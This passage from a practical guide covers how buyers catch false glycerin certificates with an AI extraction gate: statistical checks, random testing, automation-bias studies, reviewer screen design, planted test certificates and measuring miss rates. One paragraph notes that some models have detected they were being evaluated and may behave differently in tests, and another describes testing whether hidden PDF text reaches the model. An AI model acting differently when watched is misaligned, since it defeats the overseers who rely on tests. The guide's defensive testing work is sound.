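A match like this is a good reason to ask for the raw data, but a buyer who tracks 1,000 such series across different suppliers and tests should expect nearly one match by chance. Some results should also be identical. If the laboratory can't measure chloride below 1 mg/kg, it will report every clean lot as "less than 1". The code should therefore look for repetition only in tests whose results normally vary.

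Data can also be too clean. FDA's manual recommends checking a laboratory's work with a separate sample when its charts are exceptionally clean for a product that usually gives several peaks, or when it finds no microbes in a product that often contains them. Another warning sign is a series of results that all fall just inside the limit. FDA's example is repeated mercury results of 0.9 parts per million in swordfish, where 1 part per million would break the rules.

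Code can also check whether certificates for different lots contain the same set of figures, as FDA did with the copied animal studies. A buyer may still miss copied figures, because a laboratory with many customers may never send the same buyer a duplicate.

A fraudster can avoid all these patterns by generating random figures within a plausible range. The buyer can still catch some of these fraudsters by comparing their certificates with its own tests. Suppose the buyer measured water contents of 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.6% in four lots, while the supplier's certificates gave 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. Every result is within the limit of 0.5% except the buyer's last one, and the supplier's figures look natural. If both laboratories measured the same glycerin with reasonable precision, the supplier's figures should rise and fall with the buyer's, but they don't. Four lots are too few to be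 sure that the supplier invented its figures, and drums that differ within a lot could produce the same disagreement.

### Testing a sample

The buyer's own test is the only one of these checks that examines the glycerin itself. For a claim that a certificate may settle, such as purity, the buyer can test some lots and rely on certificates for the rest. FDA aims to collect its own samples for 10% of each private laboratory's work, and it raises that share if it finds problems. It collects some samples at random and others because of a specific concern, such as a laboratory's first report of a particular kind.

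Suppose all 20 lots from one supplier are false, and each lot has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen for a test that always detects the fault. A single lot escapes testing with a probability of 0.9, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The buyer would therefore discover the fraud about 88% of the time. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| False lots | Share of lots tested | Chance that the test detects the fault | Chance of at least one detection |
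|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 10 | 100% | 88% |
| 20 | 1 in 7 | 100% | 95% |
| 20 | 1 in 10 | 50% | 64% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 100% | 41% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 100% | 19% |

A test might detect only half the false lots if half the drums in each lot are good and the buyer samples one drum. It might detect none if it's the wrong test, such as infrared absorption for diethylene glycol. And if the glycerin is pure but the laboratory invented the results, every lot will pass the buyer's test and the false certificates will go unnoticed.

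Random testing is also too slow to protect every batch of medicine. In a long series of false lots, an average of nine would get through before the first test. This may be acceptable for errors in water content but disastrous for poison. It makes sense to test every lot from a new supplier at first and a smaller share later.

The seller must not be able to predict which lots the buyer will test. If the buyer always tests two lots out of every 20, it is certain to catch a seller whose lots all fail to match their certificates, but a seller who learns that both tests are over can send anything in the remaining lots. The buyer can prevent this by making a random draw for each delivery after the drums arrive.

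The buyer's result can contradict the certificate even if the laboratory reported honestly. FDA's manual warns that the substance may be unevenly distributed or the sample may have been taken incorrectly, and suggests taking more samples or visiting the laboratory if the cause is unclear. In the meantime, the buyer should hold all stock from that supplier and test any samples it kept from earlier lots, including lots it approved on certificates alone.

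## Designing human review that catches false certificates

Many of the checks in a document gate end with a drum on hold until somebody has looked into it. How much that person can find out depends on what the company gives them to work with:

| What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can catch |
|---|---|
| Only the model's extracted fields | Impossible values, which code can catch too |
| The fields and the original page | Reading errors, missing footnotes and visible signs of forgery |
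| The page, outside sources and time to use them | Consistent forgeries as well |

If a trader changes the water content on a certificate from 0.9% to 0.3%, a reviewer who has only that certificate can confirm only that it shows 0.3%. To find the original figure, the reviewer has to get the laboratory's own copy.

The closest experiment to this comes from lending. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three experienced people to review bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents had forged every file by replacing the names, addresses and account numbers in genuine documents, leaving the amounts and layout unchanged. The reviewers didn't know this and couldn't contact the banks or employers.

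The reviewers returned 132 judgements, of which 14 (10.6%) gave a reason that pointed to a real alteration. All 14 concerned numbers that didn't match, such as two versions of an account number. Reviewers reported a mismatch in 9 of the 23 cases where it was inside one document, and in 5 of the 78 where it was only between documents. They caught none of the 31 forgeries in which the researchers' own checks had found no mismatch. Some reviewers also thought that the transactions looked cropped or the background looked wrong, but the genuine statements looked the same.

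Three people are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and the study comes from a company that sells fraud detection. The reviewers also had little time. The job paid $25 or $30 and was advertised as taking one to three hours, which is about one to four minutes a file. But code that compares account numbers could have found most of the mismatches they missed, and more care would not have helped with the 31 consistent forgeries.

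Training reviewers to spot fakes by eye is unlikely to solve the problem. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of how well people recognise AI-made content, reports an average accuracy of 58%, not much better than guessing.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who has the page may not use it properly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It persists with new AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by confirming a water content of 0.3% when the page gives 0.9%. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem, such as a footnote about a failed test, because the machine didn't flag it.

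In *Bias in the Loop*, the largest experiment on document work, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the values themselves and copied the kinds of mistakes that language models make.

The participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits. They caught about 77% of the values taken from the wrong row or column and accepted the rest, even though the right value was in front of them. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying a rule about which emissions counted. They spent about as long on wrong values as on right ones. Participants who liked AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference.

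Most of these people were online workers with no stake in the result. Professionals did better in Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, which compared two ways of extracting 9,341 items from medical studies. Accuracy was 91.0% when a person checked values extracted by a version of Claude, and 89.0% when people did all the work. Major error rates were similar, at 2.5% and 2.7%, and AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Human checks of a model's reading can therefore still be useful despite automation bias. But the documents were honest, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking the model's work makes people worse at noticing forgeries.

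Experiments in medicine have tested how incorrect AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

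The effect was much larger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* They gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all right, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

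The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes four studies that found no automation bias, all of which tested experts on their usual kind of work. Three other studies that tested experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. A buyer should therefore prefer a chemist to a temporary clerk as a reviewer, but expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias, since the radiologists who showed it were also experts reading the kind of image they read at work.

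*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer can compare a number with the page in seconds, but confirming it with a laboratory in another time zone may take days. Reviewers are therefore probably most tempted to trust the gate on the claims that it can do least to verify by reading the document.

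### Rare targets

False certificates are probably uncommon at most companies, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well as when they were common, but needed more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ significantly from novices. The small studies tended to show the largest effects, so the average may be too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed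 more of the misses to inattention in their study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

These experiments used letters, X-rays, baggage scans and similar images, not certificates, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for certificate review. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, because this constantly reminded them that targets were rare. Certificate reviewers seldom get such feedback, so the effect might be milder for them. But a reviewer who has approved 5,000 certificates without finding a false one may still need a lot of evidence before holding the next drum.

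### Comparing the designs

The table compares six ways of organising review for a company that receives 200 certificates a day. Its illustrative times are two minutes to compare a certificate with the model's fields, one more minute if the reviewer reads the key values before seeing those fields, and 20 minutes for a full outside check.

| Design | Reviewer time per day | Main benefit | Main weakness |
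|---|---|---|---|
| Review every certificate against its page | 6 h 40 min | Catches many reading errors | Misses consistent forgeries |
| Review only flagged certificates, if the gate flags 20% | 1 h 20 min | Saves time | Most consistent forgeries never reach a person |
| Full outside checks on ten random certificates | 3 h 20 min | Can catch forgeries that look perfect | Leaves 190 certificates unaudited |
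| Blind reading of every certificate before the model's answer appears | 10 h | Makes reviewers less dependent on the model | Still relies on the page |
| Two reviewers for every certificate | 13 h 20 min | May catch one person's mistakes | Both lack the same evidence |
| Ten known false certificates added to a full page review | 20 min extra | Can keep reviewers alert | Helps mainly with similar forgeries |

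Reviewing every certificate is worthwhile if reading errors are the main concern. In healthcare, *For the record* reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were particularly hard to find because the editor had to notice something missing. A reviewer who only compares the model's fields with the page will have the same difficulty with a footnote the model left out.

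The argument for reviewing only flagged cases is that most human checks add nothing. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated about 7,000 model checks on fields in 200 applications, and on average 76% needed no human intervention. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) tested how accurately a model extracted data from ultrasound reports, and found 97.3% accuracy for dates, 92.7% for numbers and only 77.3% for categories. It recommends that code check the reliable fields and people always review the others. To catch reading errors, a buyer could reasonably divide the work similarly, with code checking the numbers and people reviewing the footnotes and comments.

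This design fails to catch forgeries. If the gate flags 20% of genuine certificates because of faint scans, odd dates or low confidence, it flags about the same share of consistent forgeries, so about 80 out of 100 never reach a person. The reviewer checks the other 20 for the fault the gate flagged. For example, the reviewer sees that a scan is faint, reads the value correctly and releases the drum. If the reviewer has only the page, all 100 forgeries get through.

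Warnings can still help people who know enough to spot the error themselves. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. Some doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT generally was and saw a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. However, a similar signal might well show green for a consistent forgery.

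Random audits avoid this problem because the appearance of a certificate doesn't affect its chance of selection. Like random tests of samples, they catch persistent fraud eventually but not quickly. If a supplier sends one forged certificate a week and the buyer audits 5% of all certificates, the chance of auditing at least one forgery within a year is about 93%, but on average 19 forgeries get through before one is audited. The auditor also has to consult outside sources, because selecting a certificate at random doesn't make it any easier to judge from the page.

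In a blind reading, the reviewer records a value before seeing the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when asked to decide first. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate still switched to the AI's side of a medical threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. In 38 of those 67, their first answer had been right. A gate can catch such switches by saving the first reading and holding the drum if that reading differs from the model's. To save time, the reviewer could enter only the values that decide the release.

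Having two people review each certificate doubles the cost, and the evidence that it reduces misses is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which two searchers missed fewer rare targets and another in which they didn't. A second person may catch some of the first one's reading errors but, like a second model, has no additional evidence against a consistent forgery, so that person would be more useful contacting laboratories.

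A model is cheaper as a second reviewer but may not be a good one. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data from published papers and asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong dates. It also missed all 40 cells that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced values.

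Some evidence suggests that people and models make different mistakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four models to identify AI-generated photographs of the kind used as evidence in disputes, including receipts. The people's errors were largely unrelated to the models' errors, while the four models tended to make the same ones. That favours pairing a person with a model over pairing two models. But people did no better than chance on images from the two best generators, and the models detected, on average, only 5.9% of the images from one of those generators.

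### Adding known false certificates

Airport security already uses a version of this method. Software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, then immediately tells the screener that the threat was fake. Becker and colleagues tested whether such planted targets also help people find real ones. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, a tenth of which contained a T. The students found more real targets when the researchers added practice images with known targets, without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

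The planted targets helped people find only targets of the same kind. When people searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were Ts, they got no better at finding Os. A company that plants only crude forgeries with misaligned text may therefore train its reviewers to look for misaligned text. Some planted certificates should look faultless, so that reviewers can catch them only with an outside check.

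The company could make a false certificate to test reviewers by changing the water content on a genuine one from 0.9% to 0.3%, with the supplier's and laboratory's consent. A reviewer who asks the laboratory for its copy will find the difference. The system must keep a hidden label on every planted certificate so that it can't cause real goods to be released or damage the supplier's record. Reviewers should know that the company plants false certificates, but not which ones they are.

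The experiments used many planted targets, usually one in every six images or one in every four. At one in six, a company with 200 certificates a day would have to add 40 planted ones. Ten might be enough to help a little. In one version of the experiment with two letters, ten of the 200 images contained a planted target of the less common kind, and people found slightly more of the real ones. That improvement was only just statistically significant, and none of these experiments involved checking documents.

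The company should tell reviewers promptly when they miss a planted certificate, so that they learn which check would have caught it. It should not confirm after every ordinary approval that the certificate was genuine. The company usually doesn't know that, and Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that constant confirmation would make reviewers more reluctant to report a rare forgery.

### What one reviewer can do in a day

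If one reviewer spends two minutes on each of 200 certificates, the work takes:

200 × 2 minutes = 400 minutes = 6 hours 40 minutes

After breaks and interruptions, little of an eight-hour day remains, so reviewers have no time to contact issuers. Two minutes is enough to compare a few values with the page. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, checking only one value at a time.

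The same 400 minutes would allow a full outside check on 20 certificates, at 20 minutes each. In that time, the reviewer could look up the laboratory and its scope, search the stock records, send an enquiry and later compare the reply with the extracted values. The reply may take several days and hold up the drum, but the reviewer can work on other certificates in the meantime.

Suppose that two of each day's 200 certificates are internally consistent forgeries, and that the laboratories named on them are honest and answer every enquiry. Reviewing every page would catch neither. Asking the laboratories about 20 certificates chosen at random would catch an average of 0.2 forgeries a day, or one in a five-day week. If the company's selection method made a forgery three times as likely as the average certificate to be among the 20, it would catch an average of three a week. The other seven of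 the week's ten forgeries would still get through, so these checks can't replace the buyer's own test for diethylene glycol.

The company could choose perhaps 15 of the 20 by risk, such as those that come from new suppliers, cover unusually cheap lots, show a change of manufacturer, or lack a signature from an issuer that normally signs. It should pick the other five at random, since its judgment of risk may be wrong.

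Under this plan, no person compares the other 180 certificates with their pages, so the company would have to rely on code and a second extraction to catch reading errors. If these checks held another 20 certificates, the reviewer would need 40 more minutes to resolve them, for a total of 7 hours 20 minutes. That is too much for one person every day, so the company would need more staff or fewer checks. It should not shorten each outside check so much that the reviewer only has time to look at a letterhead.

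### The review screen

The order in which information appears on the screen matters:

1. The reviewer first sees an image of the whole page and types in the lot number and the values that decide the release.
2. The model's values then appear beside the page, each linked to its source. Code marks any difference from the reviewer's entries.
3. The screen marks text that the model did not extract, so that the reviewer can look for footnotes and failed tests.
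4. Each outside check appears with its source, date and answer. If nobody has done a check, the screen shows "not done".
5. The reviewer approves or holds the drum.

The links save time, but they could also lead people to read only the highlighted words. This kind of false reassurance was one of the main concerns at the workshops for *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool for extracting data from ultrasound reports. Showing the whole page first should reduce the risk.

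Reviewers should be able to hold a drum with one click and explain why afterwards. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one let more wrong values through. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy didn't fall, but a false approval in medicine is worse than a false hold. The screen should not have a button for approving a whole batch, or a green light based only on the model's reading.

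### Authority, pressure and records

A reviewer needs the authority to hold goods without asking the production manager, and production staff must not be able to release them. Only a named person in the quality department should be able to overrule the reviewer, and that person should give a reason. Pay matters too, as the production bonuses at Sapa showed. A reviewer whose bonus depends on certificates cleared per hour has a motive to skip the telephone call.

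Time pressure can also make mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one about 7% of the time, whether or not they were short of time. In those cases, their answers were further from the truth under time pressure, but the numbers were small, so this is weak evidence. A reviewer will find it harder to hold a drum of glycerin if it is the only one in the factory, so a company can reduce the pressure by ordering early enough to keep spare stock.

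The log should show what the reviewer actually did. Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, recommend limiting access to qualified people and recording their decisions, overrides and feedback. For each certificate, a document gate should keep:

- the original file, the model's version and the values it extracted
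- the reviewer's first reading and any later change
- the outside checks, including who answered and what they sent
- the decision, the time, the reason and the name of anyone who overruled it

ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* explains that Europe's draft Annex 22 also calls for such records and for monitoring the operator's performance when language models are used for non-critical tasks in medicine manufacturing.

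### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

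Most gates for suppliers' certificates probably fall outside these rules. An AI system is generally high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs independent assessment under certain EU product laws. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act, such as recruitment or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Checking a glycerin certificate isn't on the list, and purchasing software isn't normally a component of the goods it approves. The same software might be high-risk if an employer used it to screen applicants' diplomas. The list also includes safety components used in running gas, water and electricity supplies, so a company that uses its gate this way should get legal advice.

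The high-risk duties don't apply yet. A law in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

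## Measuring the false-approval rate and watching it in use

A company can have outside checks, trained reviewers and full records and still not know how many false certificates its gate approves. Extraction accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose the company receives 10,000 certificates a year, of which 100 report false values that fall within the specification's limits and the rest are genuine and within the limits. If the model extracts every value correctly and code compares the values with the specification, the gate approves all 10,000. Its extraction accuracy is 100%, and 99% of its decisions are correct, but it misses every false certificate.

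### Three layers of checks

The company then adds outside checks that catch 80% of the false certificates, reviewers who catch 30% of the rest, and laboratory tests on a random 10% of the remaining lots. These rates are assumptions to show the arithmetic, not measurements from a real gate. If the laboratory test always detects the fault, about 13 false approvals remain:

100 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 12.6

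Better outside checks would help most. If they caught 90% instead of 80%, false approvals would fall by half, to 6.3. If the reviewers caught 40% instead of 30%, 10.8 would remain. Doubling the laboratory tests would leave 11.2.

But the 80% holds only if somebody does an outside check on every certificate. The company receives about 40 each working day, so at 20 minutes each the checks would take more than 13 hours, or two people's time. If one person checks a random half, 60 false certificates get past this layer and about 38 get past all three. The 30% may also be too high, since the loan reviewers in the experiment by Ren and colleagues identified a real alteration in only about 11% of their judgements.

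Multiplying the rates also assumes that each layer works as well on the certificates that the others missed as it does on the rest. Suppose the reviewers earned their 30% in a test where they caught only crude forgeries from invented laboratories. The outside checks would have caught those anyway, so the reviewers would add nothing. The table shows how many of the 100 false certificates remain after each layer:

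| Situation | Outside checks | Review | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer works equally well on what the others miss | 20 | 14 | 12.6 |
| Reviewers catch only what the outside checks also catch | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| In addition, the laboratory test can't detect the remaining faults | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All 100 come from laboratories that invent results and confirm them | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The last row assumes 100 different suppliers. With fewer, the first failed test would lead the buyer to hold the supplier's other lots.

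To measure this overlap, the company should run every layer on every test certificate, even after an earlier layer has held it. It can then count the certificates that all the layers missed.

### Building the test set

The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S and the European Commission gives detailed instructions for testing a model. Companies may also apply its principles to language models in non-critical work, and a buyer can use its methods for any gate. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, give early 2027 as the annex's planned publication date.

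The draft calls for test data that cover all common and rare variations, with enough examples in each subgroup to measure performance on it with statistical confidence. A document gate needs three groups of test files.

The first test documents should be honest certificates that are hard to read, including some with decimal commas, several lots on one page, "less than" signs or footnotes, and some that were faxed. Some must report failing results, because only those can reveal a reading error that would release a bad drum. To measure false holds, others should be genuine but look suspicious, such as a manufacturer's certificate with a trader's logo. Two people should record the correct values separately and settle any differences.

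The second group consists of false certificates of all five kinds:

| Kind | How to make one | What can expose a careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Forged outright | Write a new certificate in the name of a real laboratory | The laboratory's reply |
| Genuine but altered | Change one result on a genuine certificate | The laboratory's own copy |
| Real laboratory, false result | Have a laboratory issue an invented result and confirm it when asked | The buyer's own test |
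| Genuine, but for another lot | Attach a genuine certificate to a different drum | Stock records or the buyer's own test |
| Copied along a chain | Retype a certificate on a trader's letterhead without the manufacturer's name | Enquiries that lead back to the manufacturer |

The laboratories must consent, and the files need the same hidden labels as the false certificates that a company plants to keep its reviewers alert. Each kind should have crude and careful versions. To include the buyer's own test, the company can prepare a sample of glycerin with, say, 0.9% water and send it with a certificate that lists it as 0.3%.

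PIC/S advises against using generative AI to create test data and wants companies to justify any such use, although a language model could quickly write hundreds of false certificates. One danger is that the gate learns to recognise the generator's style. Editing certificates by hand can cause the same problem if only the false files have passed through a particular PDF editor, so the company should open and save some genuine certificates in the same editor.

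The third group tests the ingestion layer with harmless files. Liu and Ming made a one-page PDF for each of their 25 kinds of mismatch and put a unique, meaningless code in its extracted text. If the code appears in the gate's extracted fields, the gate has used text that a person could not see. The company should run a matching file without the mismatch as a control, and run each file several times. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the code appears in eight of them, the true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

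### Keeping it separate

If developers change the prompt whenever the gate misses a test certificate, the gate will get better at those certificates without necessarily getting better at others. PIC/S wants companies to restrict access to the test data, log every access, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how often they use each item. People who have had access should not help train the model. In a small organisation, they may do so, but only alongside a colleague who hasn't had access.

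For a document gate, the same rule should cover prompts, confidence thresholds and the code that looks for faults. All variations on one forgery must go into either the tuning material or the test set, not both. Otherwise, a developer could write a check for a forged letterhead and then test it on the same letterhead with a different lot number. Certificates already on the web also make poor test cases, because a rented model may have been trained on them.

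The test files should arrive through the ordinary inbox under ordinary names, since a name like "forgery_07.pdf" would reveal the test to both the model and the reviewer. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST, that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests.

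### Reporting miss rates by kind

An average miss rate can hide a kind of fraud that the gate hardly ever catches. These invented results are for a test with 60 false certificates of each kind:

| Kind | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forged outright | 0 of 60 | 0% |
| Genuine but altered | 2 of 60 | 3% |
| Real laboratory, false result | 42 of 60 | 70% |
| Genuine, but for another lot | 3 of 60 | 5% |
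| Copied along a chain | 1 of 60 | 2% |
| All | 48 of 300 | 16% |

If the company's next fraud resembles the one at Sapa, 70% is a much better guide than 16%. Adding more outright forgeries to the test would also lower the average without improving the gate. A gate that holds every certificate has a miss rate of zero, so the same report should include the share of honest certificates that the gate held.

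Before the test, the company should set the highest miss rate it will accept for each kind. PIC/S allows different criteria for different subgroups and says an expert in the process should approve them in advance. The company could get the human baseline that the draft calls for by running the same certificates through the old procedure, without the model.

### How much a clean result proves

The gate in the table missed none of the 60 outright forgeries, but it might miss the 61st. If its true miss rate for that kind is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

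(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*:

| False certificates tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To claim a miss rate under 1%, a company therefore needs to test about 300 false certificates and miss none. To make the claim for each of the five kinds, it needs about 1,500 in total. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 475 certificates to support the same claim. The three-layer gate would miss about 38 of 300, so it could not support the claim.

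After a miss, the company can't discard the result and repeat the test until it gets one with no misses. A gate with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss, but if the test is run five times, the chance of at least one such result is about 22%. PIC/S requires companies to investigate and document any failure to meet the criteria.

The trials must also be independent. If the company makes 300 files by changing the lot numbers on ten forgeries, and the gate treats all copies of a forgery alike, the company has run only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26% rather than 1%.

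The bound assumes that future false certificates will have the same mix of fraud as those in the test. Suppose none of the 300 test certificates came from a laboratory that invents results. If such laboratories issue a tenth of the false certificates the company receives, and the gate approves all of those, it misses at least 10% of false certificates. Some forgers will also change their methods after a failed attempt. The company should therefore have someone who knows the gate's checks try to get false certificates past it. It should report those results separately, because the attempts aren't a random sample and so 3/*n* doesn't apply.

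### Changes that require a new test

A test result applies to the gate as it was on the day of the test. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends that medical device makers keep their production and quality software in a "validated state" throughout its life. The guidance covers AI tools and cloud services, and matches the amount of testing to the harm a failure could cause. It isn't binding and wasn't written for glycerin buyers, but they can use the same approach. FDA lets device makers draw on a software supplier's tests. A glycerin buyer's software supplier may well have tested extraction, but it can't have tested the buyer's reviewers or the laboratories that answer the buyer's enquiries.

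PIC/S wants companies to assess every change to the model, the system around it or the process, and to justify any decision not to retest. For a document gate, that might mean:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything |
| New PDF parser or OCR software | The ingestion files and the honest certificates, then the altered ones |
| Same model through another hosting route | The ingestion files first, then everything |
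| New prompt, schema or confidence threshold | The honest certificates and all five kinds of false ones |
| New material, language or supplier layout | New certificates of that type |
| New reviewers, or less time for each certificate | The reviewers, with planted false certificates |

The hosting route is on the list because different services can give the same model different text from the same PDF. Intended improvements also need testing, since a parser that removes more hidden text might also remove genuine footnotes.

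A cloud provider may change its parser without telling anyone. EMA asked the experts at its 2026 workshop how manufacturers could keep such changes visible, and how controls around a model could stay validated when the model changes.

Liu and Ming offer a partial answer. They made a four-page PDF that different parsers read differently, and the extracted text distinguished all 16 PDF tools they tested. Two short files were enough to distinguish seven document loaders that work with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. A company could run such files every morning and stop automatic approvals if the output changes. Liu and Ming caution that a commercial service's output indicates a type of parser, not an exact version, so the provider may have changed something even if the output stays the same. The company should also run a fixed set of honest certificates each day and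 compare the extracted values with the previous day's.

### What to log

The reviewer's record shows who approved a drum and why, but finding the cause of a false approval takes more. For each certificate, the log should also contain:

- the text and page images that the model received
- the versions of the parser, OCR software, prompt, schema and specification, and the hosting route
- the result of every check, including the ones that found nothing
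- the manufacturer, laboratory, traders and lot number, in fields that staff can search
- the places where the company stored, used or sold the goods

If the log lacks the text that the model received, nobody can tell later whether the model misread 0.9% or the parser gave it 0.3%. Supplier and laboratory names need their own fields because a search by supplier won't find all the reports from a laboratory that several suppliers use. The company should keep the log at least as long as anyone might use the goods, which could be years for a syrup like the one in Panama and decades for aluminium.

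### Signals that something has changed

The hold rate may fall because suppliers have improved, because staff have fixed a cause of false holds, or because the model has started to leave out footnotes. If the gate normally holds 48 of 800 certificates a month and holds 24 after a parser update, the drop is probably not due to chance alone. The company should rerun the test set and have somebody read a sample of the newly approved certificates.

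The overall hold rate can stay level while one supplier's falls to zero. At Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari reports that his client found its AI tool's low ratings for the packaging site only when it compared a few months of results by site. Some patterns take that long to show. If the gate normally holds 6% of certificates, a supplier that sends 20 a month will have no holds in about 29% of months by chance, but the chance of six such months in a row is less than 1 in 1,000.

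Other changes are also worth tracking:

- The model reports fewer results as "not stated", which may mean that it has begun to fill in blanks.
- Two extractions disagree more often, or suddenly never disagree.
- Reviewers spend less time on each certificate or miss more planted ones.
- More certificates arrive in layouts that the test set doesn't cover.
- The buyer's own results drift away from a supplier's certificates.

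Monitoring reviewers is especially important if the company has tested its model only lightly. Bhandari reads the European draft as letting a company test a model less if it monitors the people who check the output. National Law Review considers whether a more reliable model might need less review at American drug makers, but FDA has not confirmed that it would accept this. Either way, the company would have to measure how many false certificates its reviewers catch.

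Random laboratory tests catch individual frauds and also show how well the gate works in use. Suppose the company tests 1,000 of the 10,000 lots that the gate would otherwise approve in a year, chosen at random, and finds no faults. By the same rule, the share of bad lots could still be as high as 3/1,000, or about 30 lots a year. If it finds one bad lot, the best estimate for the year is ten, but the true number could plausibly be from one to about 55. These estimates don't include false certificates for good glycerin or faults that the test can't detect.

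There is no proven schedule for these checks. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found that methods for monitoring AI systems in use were still at an early stage and that how often to monitor was an open question. A reasonable minimum for the company would be daily ingestion files, a monthly comparison by supplier, and a full test after every significant change.

### After a false approval

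When the company discovers a false approval, it should first put the drum and everything made from it on hold, without waiting to learn how the certificate passed. If the glycerin is already in medicine, the quality unit has to decide at once whether to recall the medicine and whom to notify. The company should also stop automatically approving any certificate that might have the same fault.

Which other lots to trace depends on the cause:

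| Cause | Earlier approvals to reopen |
|---|---|
| The sender forged or altered the certificate | Everything from that sender, whichever laboratory it named |
| The laboratory invented the result | Every certificate from that laboratory, through any supplier |
| The certificate belonged to another lot | Every delivery under that lot number, then the sender's other lots |
| Traders copied it and lost the manufacturer's name | Every lot that came through those traders |
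| The model misread an honest certificate | Every certificate with that layout since the last test that covered it |

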